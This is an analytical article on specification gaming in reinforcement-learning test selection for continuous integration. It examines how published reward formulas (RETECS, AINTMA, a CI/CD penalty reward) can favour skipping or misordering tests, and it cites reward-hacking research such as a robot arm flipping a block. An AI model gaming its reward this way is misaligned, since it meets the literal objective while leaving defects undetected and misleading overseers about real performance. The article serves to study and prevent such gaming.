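# Specification gaming in learned test selection and what it shows about reward design

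## Test selection, reinforcement learning and specification gaming

Learned test selection uses machine learning to decide which automated tests a software team runs after changing its code, in what order, and sometimes whether to run any. Some of these systems learn by trial and error. After each round of testing, a formula turns the results into a number called the reward, and training shifts the system towards choices that increase it. The formula is only a stand-in for what the team wants, which is roughly to hear about its mistakes soon without spending too much on computers. When a system earns a high reward but the team still doesn't get what it wanted, AI safety researchers call this specification gaming.

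### Regression testing and its cost

A regression is a fault that a change causes in something that used to work. Regression testing reruns existing tests to find such faults. Many teams do this as part of continuous integration (CI), in which they merge code changes often and automatically build and test the software each time. One round of building and testing is a CI cycle, which may cover one change or several. Each test that runs in a cycle returns a verdict of pass or fail.

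A team with a small program can run every test after each change, but large projects can't. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (Pan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues, 2021), a review of 29 studies, describes full runs that occupy many servers for hours or even days. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a BMW project with about 7.8 million lines of code and 6,000 tests, to which developers made some 34,000 commits (recorded changes) in 90 days. Running every test on each of those nearly 380 daily commits would take more than two million test runs a day.

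Google's Test Automation Platform at first ran, for every change, all the tests that the change could affect. By 2012, two years after the full launch, the company was running low on machines, according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025). The platform now tests many changes together, with full cycles at most once an hour according to *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026). Batching needs fewer machines but delays the results. Kondareddy and colleagues estimate that a test broken by a change takes one to two hours to start failing, and it can take four hours or more before the developer is notified or the system undoes the change. In the meantime, other people may have built on the faulty code. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes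 a similar trade-off at T-Technologies, where the largest repositories receive up to 100 commits a day and the tests run nightly.

### What each kind of decision can miss

Test prioritization means choosing the order in which tests run. If the run finishes, every test still returns a verdict, so a bad order only wastes time. Test selection means choosing which tests run at all. A skipped test returns no verdict, and if it would have failed and no later run catches the fault, the result is an escaped defect, a fault that passes through testing undetected. Build skipping goes furthest, since the system may run neither a build nor any tests for a change. The team then loses every test verdict and also doesn't find out if the code no longer compiles. FastLane, an earlier system that Plyusnin and colleagues describe, makes nearly this kind of decision by predicting whether a commit is safe enough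 to go without tests.

Prioritization becomes selection when there is a time limit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration*, Spieker, Gotlieb and colleagues (2017) gave their selector (the learned system that orders, selects or skips tests) half the time the full suite needs. Tests near the bottom of its order therefore never ran, so giving a test low priority could hide a failure just as leaving the test out would.

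Selection without any learning can avoid much of this risk. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) defines a "safe" technique as one that analyses dependencies in the source code to find every test whose execution an edit could affect. There are often a great many such tests. At T-Technologies, a method that relies on coverage maps (records of which code each test touches) and engineers' rules still picks 40 to 50 percent of the suite on one key project. Google had assumed that dependency analysis would keep demand down, but it did not. A learned selector can leave out far more tests, but it relies on predictions that may be wrong.

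### One CI cycle as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats such decisions as a loop. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering*, set out the standard parts: an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it chooses its action in each situation is its policy, usually written π. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

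J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count.

RETECS, the system that Spieker and colleagues built, shows what these words mean in a CI cycle. Take a test of a login page. Its state might be that it needs about 40 seconds, last ran yesterday, and returned pass, pass, fail, fail in its last four runs. The action is a priority for that test. The selector gives every test in the suite a priority in the same way, one at a time, and a scheduler then fills the available time from the top of the list down. The chosen tests run, and the reward formula turns their verdicts into a number for each test. (One of the three formulas that Spieker and colleagues tried pays one point for a test that ran and failed, and nothing otherwise.)

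The simplest version of RETECS then updates a table of the average reward for each of 25 possible priorities in each state. If a high priority has averaged 0.5 over four uses in the login test's state and now gets 1, the new average is (4 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Next time, the selector picks the priority with the best average, except for one choice in five, which it makes at random to keep trying alternatives. A second version replaces the table with a small neural network. After about 60 cycles, this version ordered tests roughly as well as simple fixed rules such as "recent failures first".

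The selector never receives a description of a good test run. The designers of RETECS initially put knowledge of testing only into the reward formula, so if the formula is wrong, nothing else in the system corrects the selector.

Missing verdicts make the reward formula harder to write. In live CI, only tests that run produce verdicts, so no formula can penalize the selector for a failure that nobody saw. Spieker and colleagues therefore used only zero or positive rewards. Researchers partly avoid the problem with log replay, which means training or evaluating a selector on recorded test results, so that the verdicts of tests it skips are still available for scoring. Pan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues found this approach common to the reinforcement learning studies in their review, and Leong, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google*, built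 a simulation framework for evaluating selection methods on real data. Replay does not reproduce the later effects of a missed failure, however. The developers in the record saw the failures and could repair them, whatever the selector now chooses, whereas in a live system a fault that the selector misses stays in the code and later work builds on it.

### Misspecified rewards and gaming

In an invented example, a project has three tests but time to run only two per cycle. Two of the tests have failed for months because of a known, unfixed fault. The third checks code under active development and fails in one cycle out of ten, each time because of a new fault. The team wants to learn about new faults, but its reward formula gives the selector one point for every failing test it runs.

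Running the two old failures earns 2 points per cycle and finds nothing new. Running one old failure and the live test earns 1.1 points on average and finds a new fault about every ten cycles. The useless choice therefore scores higher. This is reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the formula rewards and what its designers want, and it can be seen in the formula before any training.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call the formula in use the proxy reward and the designers' actual aim the true reward, and they sort mismatches between the two by cause. A proxy can include the right things but weigh them badly, for instance by giving saved minutes too much weight relative to caught failures. It can measure a different quantity from the intended one, as when it counts failing tests although the team cares about faults (a single fault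 may break fifty tests). Or it can cover too small a domain, as does any reward calculated only from the tests that ran. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems in RETECS, though not under these names.

The trained selector may then keep selecting the two old failures, which would be specification gaming. The usual definition, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, is behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had worked well. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding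 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, similarly count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They treat "reward hacking" as a near-synonym, though some writers use that term only for gaming during training. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, also distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking the limits that designers meant the environment to have.

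Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the mismatch a formal test. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, that is, if

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

With the proxy as the first function and the true reward as the second, the three-test project meets the definition of hackability: the proxy gives 1.1 against 2, and the count of new faults gives 0.1 against 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once all policies are allowed, including those that choose partly at random, every pair of rewards meets it unless the two rank all policies identically or one is constant. Showing that a test-selection reward is hackable is therefore weak criticism. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, which starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some baseline policy and counts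 as reward hacking only the cases where optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the baseline achieved. For test selection, a natural baseline is the team's previous method or a random order.

Nor does a misspecified reward always lead to gaming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies, in simulations that included road traffic and an Atari game, and the true reward fell in five of the nine. In the traffic case the proxy was average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that everyone else could keep moving fast. The neural network in RETECS had a single layer of 12 hidden nodes, so if early selectors of this kind show no gaming, that is only weak evidence that their rewards were sound. (On the other hand, it takes very little capacity to favour a test that always fails. A table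 of averages could manage it.)

A degenerate policy takes the same trivial action in every situation. Suppose a system that decides which builds to skip earns one point for each correct decision, and skipping is correct if the change breaks nothing. Google reported in slides on its own test data that 96 percent of changes switch no test between pass and fail. In a similar project, a system that skips every change would earn about 96 points out of 100. Specification gaming can produce such a policy, but so can a training run that breaks down. In a repository that contains only documentation, skipping every test might be the right policy.

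### Telling gaming from ordinary failure

Missed faults alone are weak evidence of specification gaming, because a selector that has learned little also misses them. Suppose the team with three tests repairs its formula so that only new failures earn points, and after ten cycles the selector still chooses more or less at random. It misses new faults and also earns little reward, so more training should help it. That would not help the selector that has settled on the two old failures, because its reward is already as high as it can go. Telling these cases apart requires recording both the missed faults and the reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

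A selector can also skip a failing test because of a wrong prediction, which is different from gaming its reward. For example, it might leave out the calendar test after a developer edits the tax module because nothing in the record connects the two. That prediction is reasonable even if the test would have failed. If the reward registers missed failures, the mistake lowers the selector's score and the next update makes a repeat less likely. But if it ignores them, the same omission can continue for months, and it becomes hard to tell from the outside whether the selector is mistaken or is doing what its reward favors. It helps to check whether running the test would have raised the reward, which would suggest a mistake.

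Teams sometimes choose to accept a loss in fault detection. If a team decides that any test longer than ten minutes runs only at night, a selector that holds those tests back is working as intended, even when a fault stays in the code until morning. Henderson and colleagues report that Google, which has to check much of its software on two processor architectures, now guarantees a run on only one of them in its regular cycles for eligible projects. The remaining tests run before release. The company estimates that this saves about 25 percent of machine costs and delays a few detections a day. The designers stated and measured this loss. When a paper doesn't specify how many missed failures would be acceptable, a reader can't always tell a trade-off from a flaw in the reward.

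### Why test selection suits the question

Most well-known examples of specification gaming come from games and simulated robots, where finding the exploit usually meant watching what the agent did. Rewards for test selection are often a line or two of arithmetic over verdicts, ranks and durations, so one can work out by hand which behaviour earns the most reward. Test histories are also available. Spieker and colleagues published two logs from ABB Robotics and used a third, released by Google, with about 1.26 million verdicts. Trivial policies are easy to score against these logs. Another set of slides from Google places test schedulers on a scale of skip rates from 0 to 100 percent, so skipping nothing and skipping everything are the two ends of the scale and can be compared with any other scheduler.

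Pan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues judged only six of the 29 studies they reviewed to be reproducible, and found that most of the available test histories contain extremely few failures. In the Google log that Spieker and colleagues used, one verdict in 400 is a failure. On such data, a selector that does almost nothing can still get a respectable score on any measure that counts passes.

Papers on test selection also rarely use the vocabulary of specification gaming. Spieker and colleagues warn that one of their rewards "could encourage undesired behavior", because tests that never ran share the credit for failures that other tests found, but they don't treat this as part of a wider problem. When Pan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues listed the gaps in the reinforcement learning studies, they named untried algorithms and the need for richer information about the tests. Readers therefore have to do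 much of the diagnosis themselves. They have to compare the reward formula with the designers' stated aim, calculate what the formula favours, and then look separately for evidence that a trained selector behaved that way.

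## Published reward formulas and the behaviour they favour

The three RETECS rewards are a good place to start working out what a published formula favours, because others have reused them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization*, Lousada and Ribeiro (2020) used all three on data from an investment bank. A later prioritization tool still offers two of them, according to its documentation page (coleman4hcs, *Reward*).

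### From verdicts to rewards in RETECS

After each cycle, RETECS uses the reward each test received to evaluate the priority it gave that test. The table version picks priorities from 25 fixed levels, while the neural network version outputs a continuous value and adds random noise to explore alternatives. The network version also stores its last 10,000 experiences and retrains on random batches of 1,000, so one cycle's rewards can influence it many times.

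RETECS therefore learns about one test at a time and never uses the suite's total reward in its updates. A formula can give the right schedule the highest total and still give individual tests misleading rewards. Spieker and colleagues considered this when they designed the rewards, and they tried both a single reward for the whole schedule and a separate reward for each test. They argue that a single reward doesn't show which tests helped, while separate rewards may neglect how the priorities work together.

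### Three rewards on four tests

For example, a test suite might have four tests of equal length, for login, payment, search and export, and a time limit that allows only two to run. Suppose a change has broken login and payment. If the selector runs the login test and then the search test, it finds one of the two failures.

In the formulas below, F is the number of tests that ran and failed, and v(t) is the verdict of test t, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The failure count reward is

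r(t) = F, for every test in the suite, whether or not it ran.

Each of the four tests gets 1 point, including the payment test. RETECS therefore records that giving the payment test a low priority earned a point, although the test would have failed. Spieker and colleagues foresaw this, but note in the reward's favour that it strengthens the influence of every priority in the suite.

The formula doesn't actually prefer to leave payment out. If payment had run in place of search, F would have been 2, and every test would have earned 2 points. The best schedule still earns the most, but the selector has to discover that. If it has only tried a low priority for tests in payment's situation, and counts untried priorities as zero, then the low priority has an average of 1 and looks like the best choice available. Even when it does try a high one, the evidence is faint. One test's own verdict adds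 at most 1 to F, while in a large suite the other tests may move F by dozens from one cycle to the next. (In the experiments, this reward did not help either version of RETECS to learn.)

Lousada and Ribeiro, perhaps unintentionally, change the formula slightly when they restate it, applying it only to the tests selected for the run, whereas Spieker and colleagues apply it to the whole suite. Under the restated formula, the payment test receives nothing because it was not selected, while the search test receives a point because it was, even though it passed. A test that never fails could therefore keep its place for as long as other tests in the run fail.

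The test case failure reward is

r(t) = 1 − v(t) if the test ran, and 0 if it did not.

Login earns 1 and the other three earn 0. This feedback is much cleaner because no test gets credit for another's failure. The formula doesn't include the order of the tests, but Spieker and colleagues argue that it accounts for order indirectly, because the selector learns to give failing tests high priorities and the scheduler runs high-priority tests first.

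That argument has a gap for the table version. Suppose a test fails with probability p whenever it runs, and priority a gets it into the schedule with probability s(a). Its expected reward is p × s(a). Since s(a) rises with priority, the top priority is at least as good as any other for every test that ever fails. A test that fails once in a hundred runs therefore has the same best priority as one that fails every second run, and the formula doesn't penalize the rarely failing test for taking the other's place. In practice, the test that fails often will earn its first point much sooner, but this head start comes from the speed of learning rather than from the formula.

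The time-ranked reward brings in the order explicitly:

r(t) = F − v(t) × (the number of failing tests that run after t).

If all four tests run, F is 2. In the order search, login, export, payment, the verdicts are pass, fail, pass, fail. Search has two failures after it and earns 2 − 2 = 0. Login earns 2, export earns 2 − 1 = 1, and payment earns 2, for a total of 5. If login and payment run first, the verdicts are fail, fail, pass, pass, every test earns 2, and the total is 8. The formula therefore works as intended as a score for a whole schedule, because it gives a higher total when the failing tests run first.

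Login, however, receives 2 points in either order, because a failing test's reward doesn't depend on its rank. Only the passing tests create an incentive for the right order, since they receive more when they move back. But most tests sometimes pass, so even a test that usually fails can average more at the back. For example, the login test might fail nine times in ten and be scheduled with two tests that always fail. At the front, it receives 3 when it fails and 0 when it passes, an average of 2.7. At the back, it receives 3 when it fails and 2 when it passes, an average of 2.9. A search test that fails one time in ten, scheduled with the same two tests, averages 0.3 at the front and 2.1 at the back.

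Both tests earn more reward at the end of the order, including the one that almost always fails. The difference in reward is nine times as large for search, so a learner that responds to the size of the difference could still produce a sensible order. The table version uses only which priority has the highest average reward. Even so, Spieker and colleagues found that it learned usefully with this reward, so the incentive to run tests late evidently doesn't determine the result by itself.

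The printed formula is also unclear about tests that did not run. The failure count reward expressly includes them and the test case failure reward gives them zero, but the time-ranked reward has no such clause. Earlier in the paper, Spieker and colleagues define a verdict as 0 if the test failed *or did not run*. Read literally, this gives an unrun test the full F, just like a failing one. The search test with two failing companions would then earn 2 points for being left out of the schedule, more than it would earn in any scheduled position except the last.

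The paper's explanation of the reward mentions only passed and failed tests, so a programmer could just as reasonably give unrun tests a reward of zero. Later versions don't clear this up. Lousada and Ribeiro define a test's status only after it has run, so their formula has no value for unrun tests. The coleman4hcs page repeats the original explanation almost word for word, but it equates the reward for a failing test with the reward under its simpler failure-based formula, even though that formula gives 1 point and the time-ranked formula gives F.

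The table shows the rewards when the login test runs first, the search test runs second and time then runs out. The time-ranked column gives both readings for the tests that did not run.

| Test | Result if run | Place | Failure count | Test case failure | Time-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | fail | first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search | pass | second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payment | fail | not run | 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 |
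| Export | pass | not run | 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 |

### The missing verdict

In the table, the rows for payment and export differ only in the result that nobody saw. All three rewards give the same score for leaving out either one, even though leaving out export was a good decision and leaving out payment was a bad one.

Spieker and colleagues would have preferred to use NAPFD, their score for evaluating finished schedules, as the reward. NAPFD rises when failing tests run early and falls when the schedule leaves some of them out. Computing it requires p, the share of all failing tests that the schedule found. Suppose a team's schedule runs login, which fails, and then search, which passes, but leaves out payment and export. If both omitted tests would have passed, p is 1 and NAPFD is 0.75. If payment would have failed and export would have passed, p is 0.5 and NAPFD is 0.125. The team sees the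 same two results either way, so it can't compute NAPFD in live CI.

RETECS gives the selector the same reward for a missed failure as for a harmless omission, which matters more here than the absence of negative rewards. Subtracting a point from every reward would make many of them negative without changing the ranking of the priorities already tried. When the selector skips payment, it forgoes the point that running it would have earned, but its records don't show that the point was available.

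Learning theorists call the general form of this problem apple tasting. A worker looks at each apple on a line and decides whether to taste it. Tasting a good apple wastes it and letting a bad one through harms the business, but the worker only finds out whether an apple is bad by tasting it. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) put the losses and the feedback in separate tables. The loss table assigns a loss to a bad apple that nobody tastes, but the feedback table has the same entry for that apple as for a good one that nobody tastes.

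Translated to testing, skipping a test that would pass costs 0, running a test that passes costs 1, running one that fails costs c, and skipping one that would fail costs m, which is at least as large as c. If a test fails with probability q, skipping it costs mq on average and running it costs (1 − q) + cq. Running it is therefore the cheaper choice when

q > 1 / (1 + m − c).

If a missed failure is as bad as 20 wasted test runs, and c is 0, the selector should run every test whose chance of failing, q, is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Following this rule doesn't require observing missed failures, but it does require an estimate of q, which the selector gets by running some tests whose results it can't yet predict. A designer can therefore include missed failures in the objective even though skipped tests produce no verdicts, but has to estimate their harm, which is harder than adding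 up verdicts.

Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks at random one of the explanations that still fit its evidence and acts as if it were true. When there is little evidence, these explanations differ a lot, and acting on some of them means tasting apples that look fine. Grant and Leslie prove that the learner's total excess loss, compared with that of a worker who knew every probability from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples. With a hundred times as many apples, the total excess is only about ten times as large, so the excess per apple shrinks towards zero.

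The proof assumes that the link between an apple's looks and its quality never changes. In a software project, the corresponding link changes as developers rewrite modules and replace tests, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. A missed fault also stays in the code, whereas a bad apple leaves the plant.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner receives no feedback when it predicts "good", so it records a star in its history in place of the label. The verdict code in RETECS has no symbol for missing feedback, so an unrun test can look like a failed one.

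### How a low priority sustains itself

Missing verdicts can also keep a test from running over many cycles. Suppose the payment test passes its first few runs under the test case failure reward and then happens to get a low priority. Time runs out before its turn, so it returns no verdict and earns 0. It also averaged 0 at its earlier, higher priorities because it passed, so nothing in the table favours moving it up again. If a developer then breaks the payment code, the test still doesn't run in the next cycle, and the selector receives the same reward of 0 for it as before the break.

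The failure count reward strengthens this loop. Whenever other tests find failures, the selector earns points for giving payment a low priority, which reinforces a choice it should abandon.

Two features of RETECS weaken the loop. Its input for each test includes the time since the last run, so the selector could learn that tests that haven't run for a long time are worth running. It also learns from tests' characteristics rather than their names, so if other tests with the same duration and history fail, the points they earn also raise the payment test's priority.

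Exploration, the random part of RETECS's choices, weakens the loop further, by an amount that depends on the version. In the table version, where one choice in five is random, a neglected test runs in roughly one cycle in ten if about half of the priority levels are high enough for a place in the schedule. In a live system the fault would still be there, so the selector would find it after about ten cycles on average, or ten days at one cycle a day. One failure is then enough to lift that priority's average above zero. The delay may be tolerable for an export button, but much less so for payments.

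The network version explores by adding normally distributed noise to the priority it would otherwise give, so it mostly tries values close to its current choice. If the lowest priority that gets scheduled is two standard deviations above payment's, the noise lifts payment into the schedule about once in 44 cycles. At three standard deviations, this happens about once in 740 cycles, which is more than twice the length of any of the three logs Spieker and colleagues used in their experiments. Exploration never stops entirely, but it almost never schedules a test whose priority has fallen far enough.

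The same loop occurs outside software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) models systems that send police to the districts where police have recorded crime. Officers find incidents where they patrol, the system counts those incidents and sends the officers back, and this continues regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from residents weaken the effect in the model but don't remove it. By analogy, bugs that developers or customers happen to find and report should reduce the neglect of a test without ending it, but test selection differs from policing, so the analogy needs to be checked.

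Researchers on test selection had seen the danger before RETECS. *A History-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Regression Testing in Resource Constrained Environments* (Kim and Porter, 2002) contrasted two ways of using a test's history. If a test's chance of selection rises with the time since it last ran, the team works through the whole suite over several sessions, but if it rises with the faults the test has recently revealed, tests that rarely reveal any seldom run. All three RETECS rewards are closer to the second method, since they give credit for failures but never for rerunning a test after a long gap.

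*Techniques for Improving Regression Testing in Continuous Integration Development Environments* (Elbaum, Rothermel and Penix, 2014) combines two criteria in a rule that selects groups of tests that failed recently and any group that has not run within a set number of hours. Elbaum, Rothermel and Penix included the second criterion because they expected that repeatedly ignoring the other groups might make testing less effective over time. On Google's records, using the longest period they tried for counting a failure as recent, the rule caught 70 to 80 percent of the failing runs while selecting at most a third of the test groups. The failures it missed came from groups that had run recently and had no recent failure, so a new failure can go undetected for up to the set number of hours. Google had a second round of testing after the code was merged as a backup.

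### One fault, several payments

All three rewards count failing tests, although the team wants to find faults. Suppose now that the login and payment tests both fail because of the same broken database connection, while the search test fails nine times in ten for an unrelated reason. If there is time for two tests, running login and payment produces 2 failures but reveals one fault. Running login and search produces, on average, 1.9 failures and reveals 1.9 faults. A reward that counts failures therefore favours login and payment, even though that pair reveals fewer faults.

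Spieker and colleagues suggest giving the selector information about failure causes so that it can avoid redundant tests. That might not help under the current rewards. A selector that had information that the login and payment failures share a cause would still receive more reward for running both tests, and it could use the information to find other tests that fail along with them. The reward itself has to change, for example by rewarding only the first failure from each cause.

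*Systemic Flakiness* (2025), a study of flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, gives some idea of the scale. Of 810 such tests in 22 projects, 606 belonged to groups that tended to fail together. The groups averaged 13.5 tests and often spanned different parts of the test code. A selector that ran a whole group could earn about 13 points for what may be a single underlying problem. The study doesn't measure ordinary faults, which may behave differently.

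A single fault can also earn points again in every cycle until somebody repairs it. This effect might be large in the bank data that Lousada and Ribeiro used. The bank ran all 1,379 tests on each of 303 commits, and 64 percent of the verdicts were failures, or about 880 failing tests per commit. Lousada and Ribeiro limited each schedule to half the time the full suite needs, which is enough for about 690 tests if they all take equally long. On an average commit, a selector could therefore fill the schedule with failing tests and earn the maximum test case failure reward. Replacing an old failure with a new one wouldn't change the total. Lousada and Ribeiro don't report how many of the failures were new, but with rates this high, most of them probably weren't.

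### The AINTMA reward

Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *AINTMA*, describe a test management system that a company with roughly 500 engineers used on 12 projects. One component chooses the tests, one after another, and receives a reward after each:

r = 100 × (new defect) + 10 × (newly covered statements) + 5 × (fast) − 5 × (redundant).

"New defect" is 1 if the test reveals a defect that nobody had seen before, and 0 otherwise. The coverage term counts the statements in the source code that the test is the first to execute. A test is "fast" if it takes less time than the median test in the suite. It is "redundant" if its Jaccard similarity to a recently run test is above 0.9. (Jaccard similarity is the overlap of two sets divided by everything in either of them. The sets here are presumably the pieces of code that each test covers.)

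Rewarding only new defects solves both problems with double rewards. If 13 tests fail because of one broken connection, the first earns 100 points and the rest earn nothing for it, in that cycle or any later one. This depends on a person or program recognizing that the failures have the same cause. Pasupuleti and colleagues don't explain how their system does this.

The weights are harder to defend. A 1 percent chance of revealing a new defect adds 1 point to a test's expected reward, while being fast adds 5. If coverage and redundancy are equal, a slow test needs more than a 5 percent chance of revealing a new defect to have a higher expected reward than a fast test that is certain to find nothing.

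Few tests reach 5 percent. In the Google records that Elbaum and colleagues analysed, 0.65 percent of the runs of large test groups failed after code was merged, compared with 0.01 percent for small groups. Even if every failure had been a new defect, the expected reward would be 0.65 points for a large group and 5.01 for a small group that ran faster than the median. The formula therefore gives the small group nearly eight times the expected reward, although the large group is 65 times as likely to fail.

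Running quick tests first has some merit. If a small group takes one second and the large group takes ten minutes, the small groups find more failures per minute despite their low failure rate, and running a hundred of them first delays the large group by less than two minutes. But the bonus depends only on whether a test finishes under the median time, so one that finishes just under it gets the same 5 points as one that finishes instantly. About half the suite is always under the median, however slow the suite becomes.

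Under a time limit, the bonus can make the formula favour tests that find nothing over a test that finds a defect. Suppose 30 minutes remain. A half-hour test that is certain to reveal a new defect earns 100 points, while thirty one-minute tests that reveal nothing earn 150 in total, provided that they count as fast and don't resemble one another. The formula deducts nothing for the defect left in the code.

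Coverage could outweigh everything else, since ten newly covered statements are worth as much as a new defect. Whether it does depends on which statements count as newly covered. If the count restarts from zero in each cycle, a test that executes 500 statements can earn 5,000 points, and a selector that maximized the reward would roughly sort tests by coverage. Pasupuleti and colleagues compared their system, AINTMA, with a method that does roughly that. On APFD, which is higher when failing tests run earlier, the coverage method averaged 64.1 percent and AINTMA 88.4 percent. Such a wide gap suggests that the coverage term counts only statements that no test had ever covered, or that the trained selector doesn't follow the formula very closely.

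Without a time limit or a discount on later rewards, this reward for test prioritization doesn't favour finding defects early. If every test runs, each new defect contributes 100 points once, through whichever test exposes it first. The coverage term totals 10 points for every statement the suite newly covers, and a test's speed doesn't depend on its position, so the defect, coverage and speed totals are the same in any order. Only the redundancy penalty can change, because it depends on which tests ran recently, and a selector can avoid it by spacing similar tests apart. A selector could therefore leave all the failing tests until the end of a 12,000-test suite without being penalised for the delay.

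AINTMA uses a discount, with γ set to 0.95, and each choice of a test counts as one step. At the start of the run, the discounted value of a new defect is 100 points if the first test finds it, about 51 if the fourteenth does and 0.6 if the hundredth does. The incentive to find defects early therefore comes entirely from γ, which most readers would take for a technical setting. The discount also favours earning every other kind of point early. If two tests don't affect each other's rewards, the discounted total is higher when the one with more expected points runs first, so a fast test with no chance of finding a defect goes ahead of a slow one with a 4 percent chance.

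The discount also applies per test, although developers measure time in minutes. A ten-minute test and a one-second test each delay the remaining rewards by one step, so running time enters the calculation only through the 5-point bonus.

None of this shows that the deployed system gamed its reward. The company's rate of escaped defects fell from 8.3 to 2.1 percent, and its average test cycle shortened from 8.0 to 5.4 hours (about a third, although the paper gives 43 percent). These figures compare one period with a later one, and Pasupuleti and colleagues concede that the engineers may simply have become better at testing. The learned prioritization did contribute something, since APFD dropped by 13.2 points when they removed it entirely. However, they report no trial with different weights, so it is impossible to tell whether the speed bonus helped, did harm, or made no difference next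 to the other signals the selector received. They say the reward took several iterations to get right, but they describe only the last one.

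## When skipping every test earns the highest reward

The AINTMA reward adds points for new defects and deducts nothing for the ones a selector misses. Some designers instead use only penalties, one for the time tests take and one for each defect that escapes. Every reward is then zero or negative, and a test is worth running only if it lowers the expected penalty for escaped defects by more than it adds to the time penalty. If the penalty for escaped defects is small enough, no test meets that condition, and the selector maximizes its expected reward by running no tests.

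### A charge for time and a fine for defects

Soni, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Workflow Optimization in CI/CD Pipelines*, trained a selector with a reward of this kind in a simulator. The selector decides how much testing each commit gets. It can run the full suite, which takes 10 minutes and catches every defect, or a partial suite, which takes 3 minutes and catches 70 percent, or no tests. Before choosing, it receives ten numbers that describe the commit, such as the size of the change and the results of earlier tests. In the simulator, 15 percent of commits contain a defect. The reward for each commit is

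r = −t − β × (defect escaped),

where t is the test time, the term in brackets is 1 if a defect escaped and 0 otherwise, and β is the size of the fine. Soni and colleagues set out to compare fines of 1, 3, 5 and 10. They recommend higher values for safety-critical software and lower ones for startups.

The paper doesn't state a unit for β, but the formula adds the fine to the test time, so both must be in the same unit. Test times are given in minutes, so a fine of 10 makes an escaped defect count as much as ten minutes of testing, which is the time needed to run the full suite once.

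If a commit contains a defect with probability p, the expected rewards are

full suite: −10

partial suite: −3 − 0.3pβ

no tests: −pβ

Partial tests take 3 minutes and remove 70 percent of the expected penalty, pβ, so skipping all tests is better than running partial ones whenever 0.7pβ is below 3. Full tests take 7 minutes more and remove the other 30 percent, so they are better than partial tests only when 0.3pβ is above 7.

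For a commit of average risk (p = 0.15), skipping every test earns a higher average reward than partial testing whenever β is below about 28.6, which is nearly three times the largest penalty on the list. At β = 10, the average reward is −1.5 for skipping, −3.45 for partial testing and −10 for the full suite.

At β = 3, skipping every test earns the highest reward even when a commit is certain to contain a defect. Letting the defect through loses 3 points, while partial tests lose 3 points for the time alone, plus 0.9 for the defects they miss. Skipping is therefore best at β = 1 and β = 3 whatever the risk, so the ten numbers that describe the commit don't affect the best choice. At β = 5, partial tests earn more than skipping only when the risk is above 86 percent, and at β = 10 only when it is above 43 percent. Since the average risk is 15 percent, no more than 35 percent of commits can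 have a risk above 43 percent, so even with the largest penalty the best policy leaves at least 65 percent of commits untested. It never runs the full suite at any of the four values of β, so it can't catch more than 70 percent of the defects.

Soni and colleagues set γ to 0.99, but counting later rewards changes little because, in the simulator as they describe it, testing one commit doesn't make the next one safer. A test result might help the selector judge later commits, but at β = 1 or 3 no such information would change its choice.

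Soni and colleagues say they want to minimize the number of defects that escape, and their own simulator adds a 15-minute delay for rollback and debugging whenever one does. That delay alone is longer than the largest penalty. If an escaped defect really delayed the team by only ten minutes, the team should stop testing, and the reward would not be flawed.

### How far the units decide the outcome

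The time penalty in the printed formula covers only the time spent on tests, so it seems to exclude the rollback delay. If the program included the delay, the penalty for an escaped defect would be β + 15. The program may also have used a different unit of time. Programmers often rescale numbers before training a neural network, and Soni and colleagues rescaled the selector's inputs, though they don't mention rescaling the rewards. If t is in tens of minutes, the time penalty is 1 for the full suite and 0.3 for the partial suite, which has the same effect as multiplying every other penalty by ten.

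The table shows the best policy under each reading. "Partial above 43%" means that running partial tests earns the most when a commit's risk exceeds 43 percent, and skipping earns the most below that.

| β | Time in minutes | Minutes, with the rollback delay in the fine | Time in tens of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always skip | partial above 27% | partial above 43% |
| 3 | always skip | partial above 24% | partial above 14%, full above 78% |
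| 5 | partial above 86% | partial above 21% | partial above 9%, full above 47% |
| 10 | partial above 43% | partial above 17%, full above 93% | partial above 4%, full above 23% |

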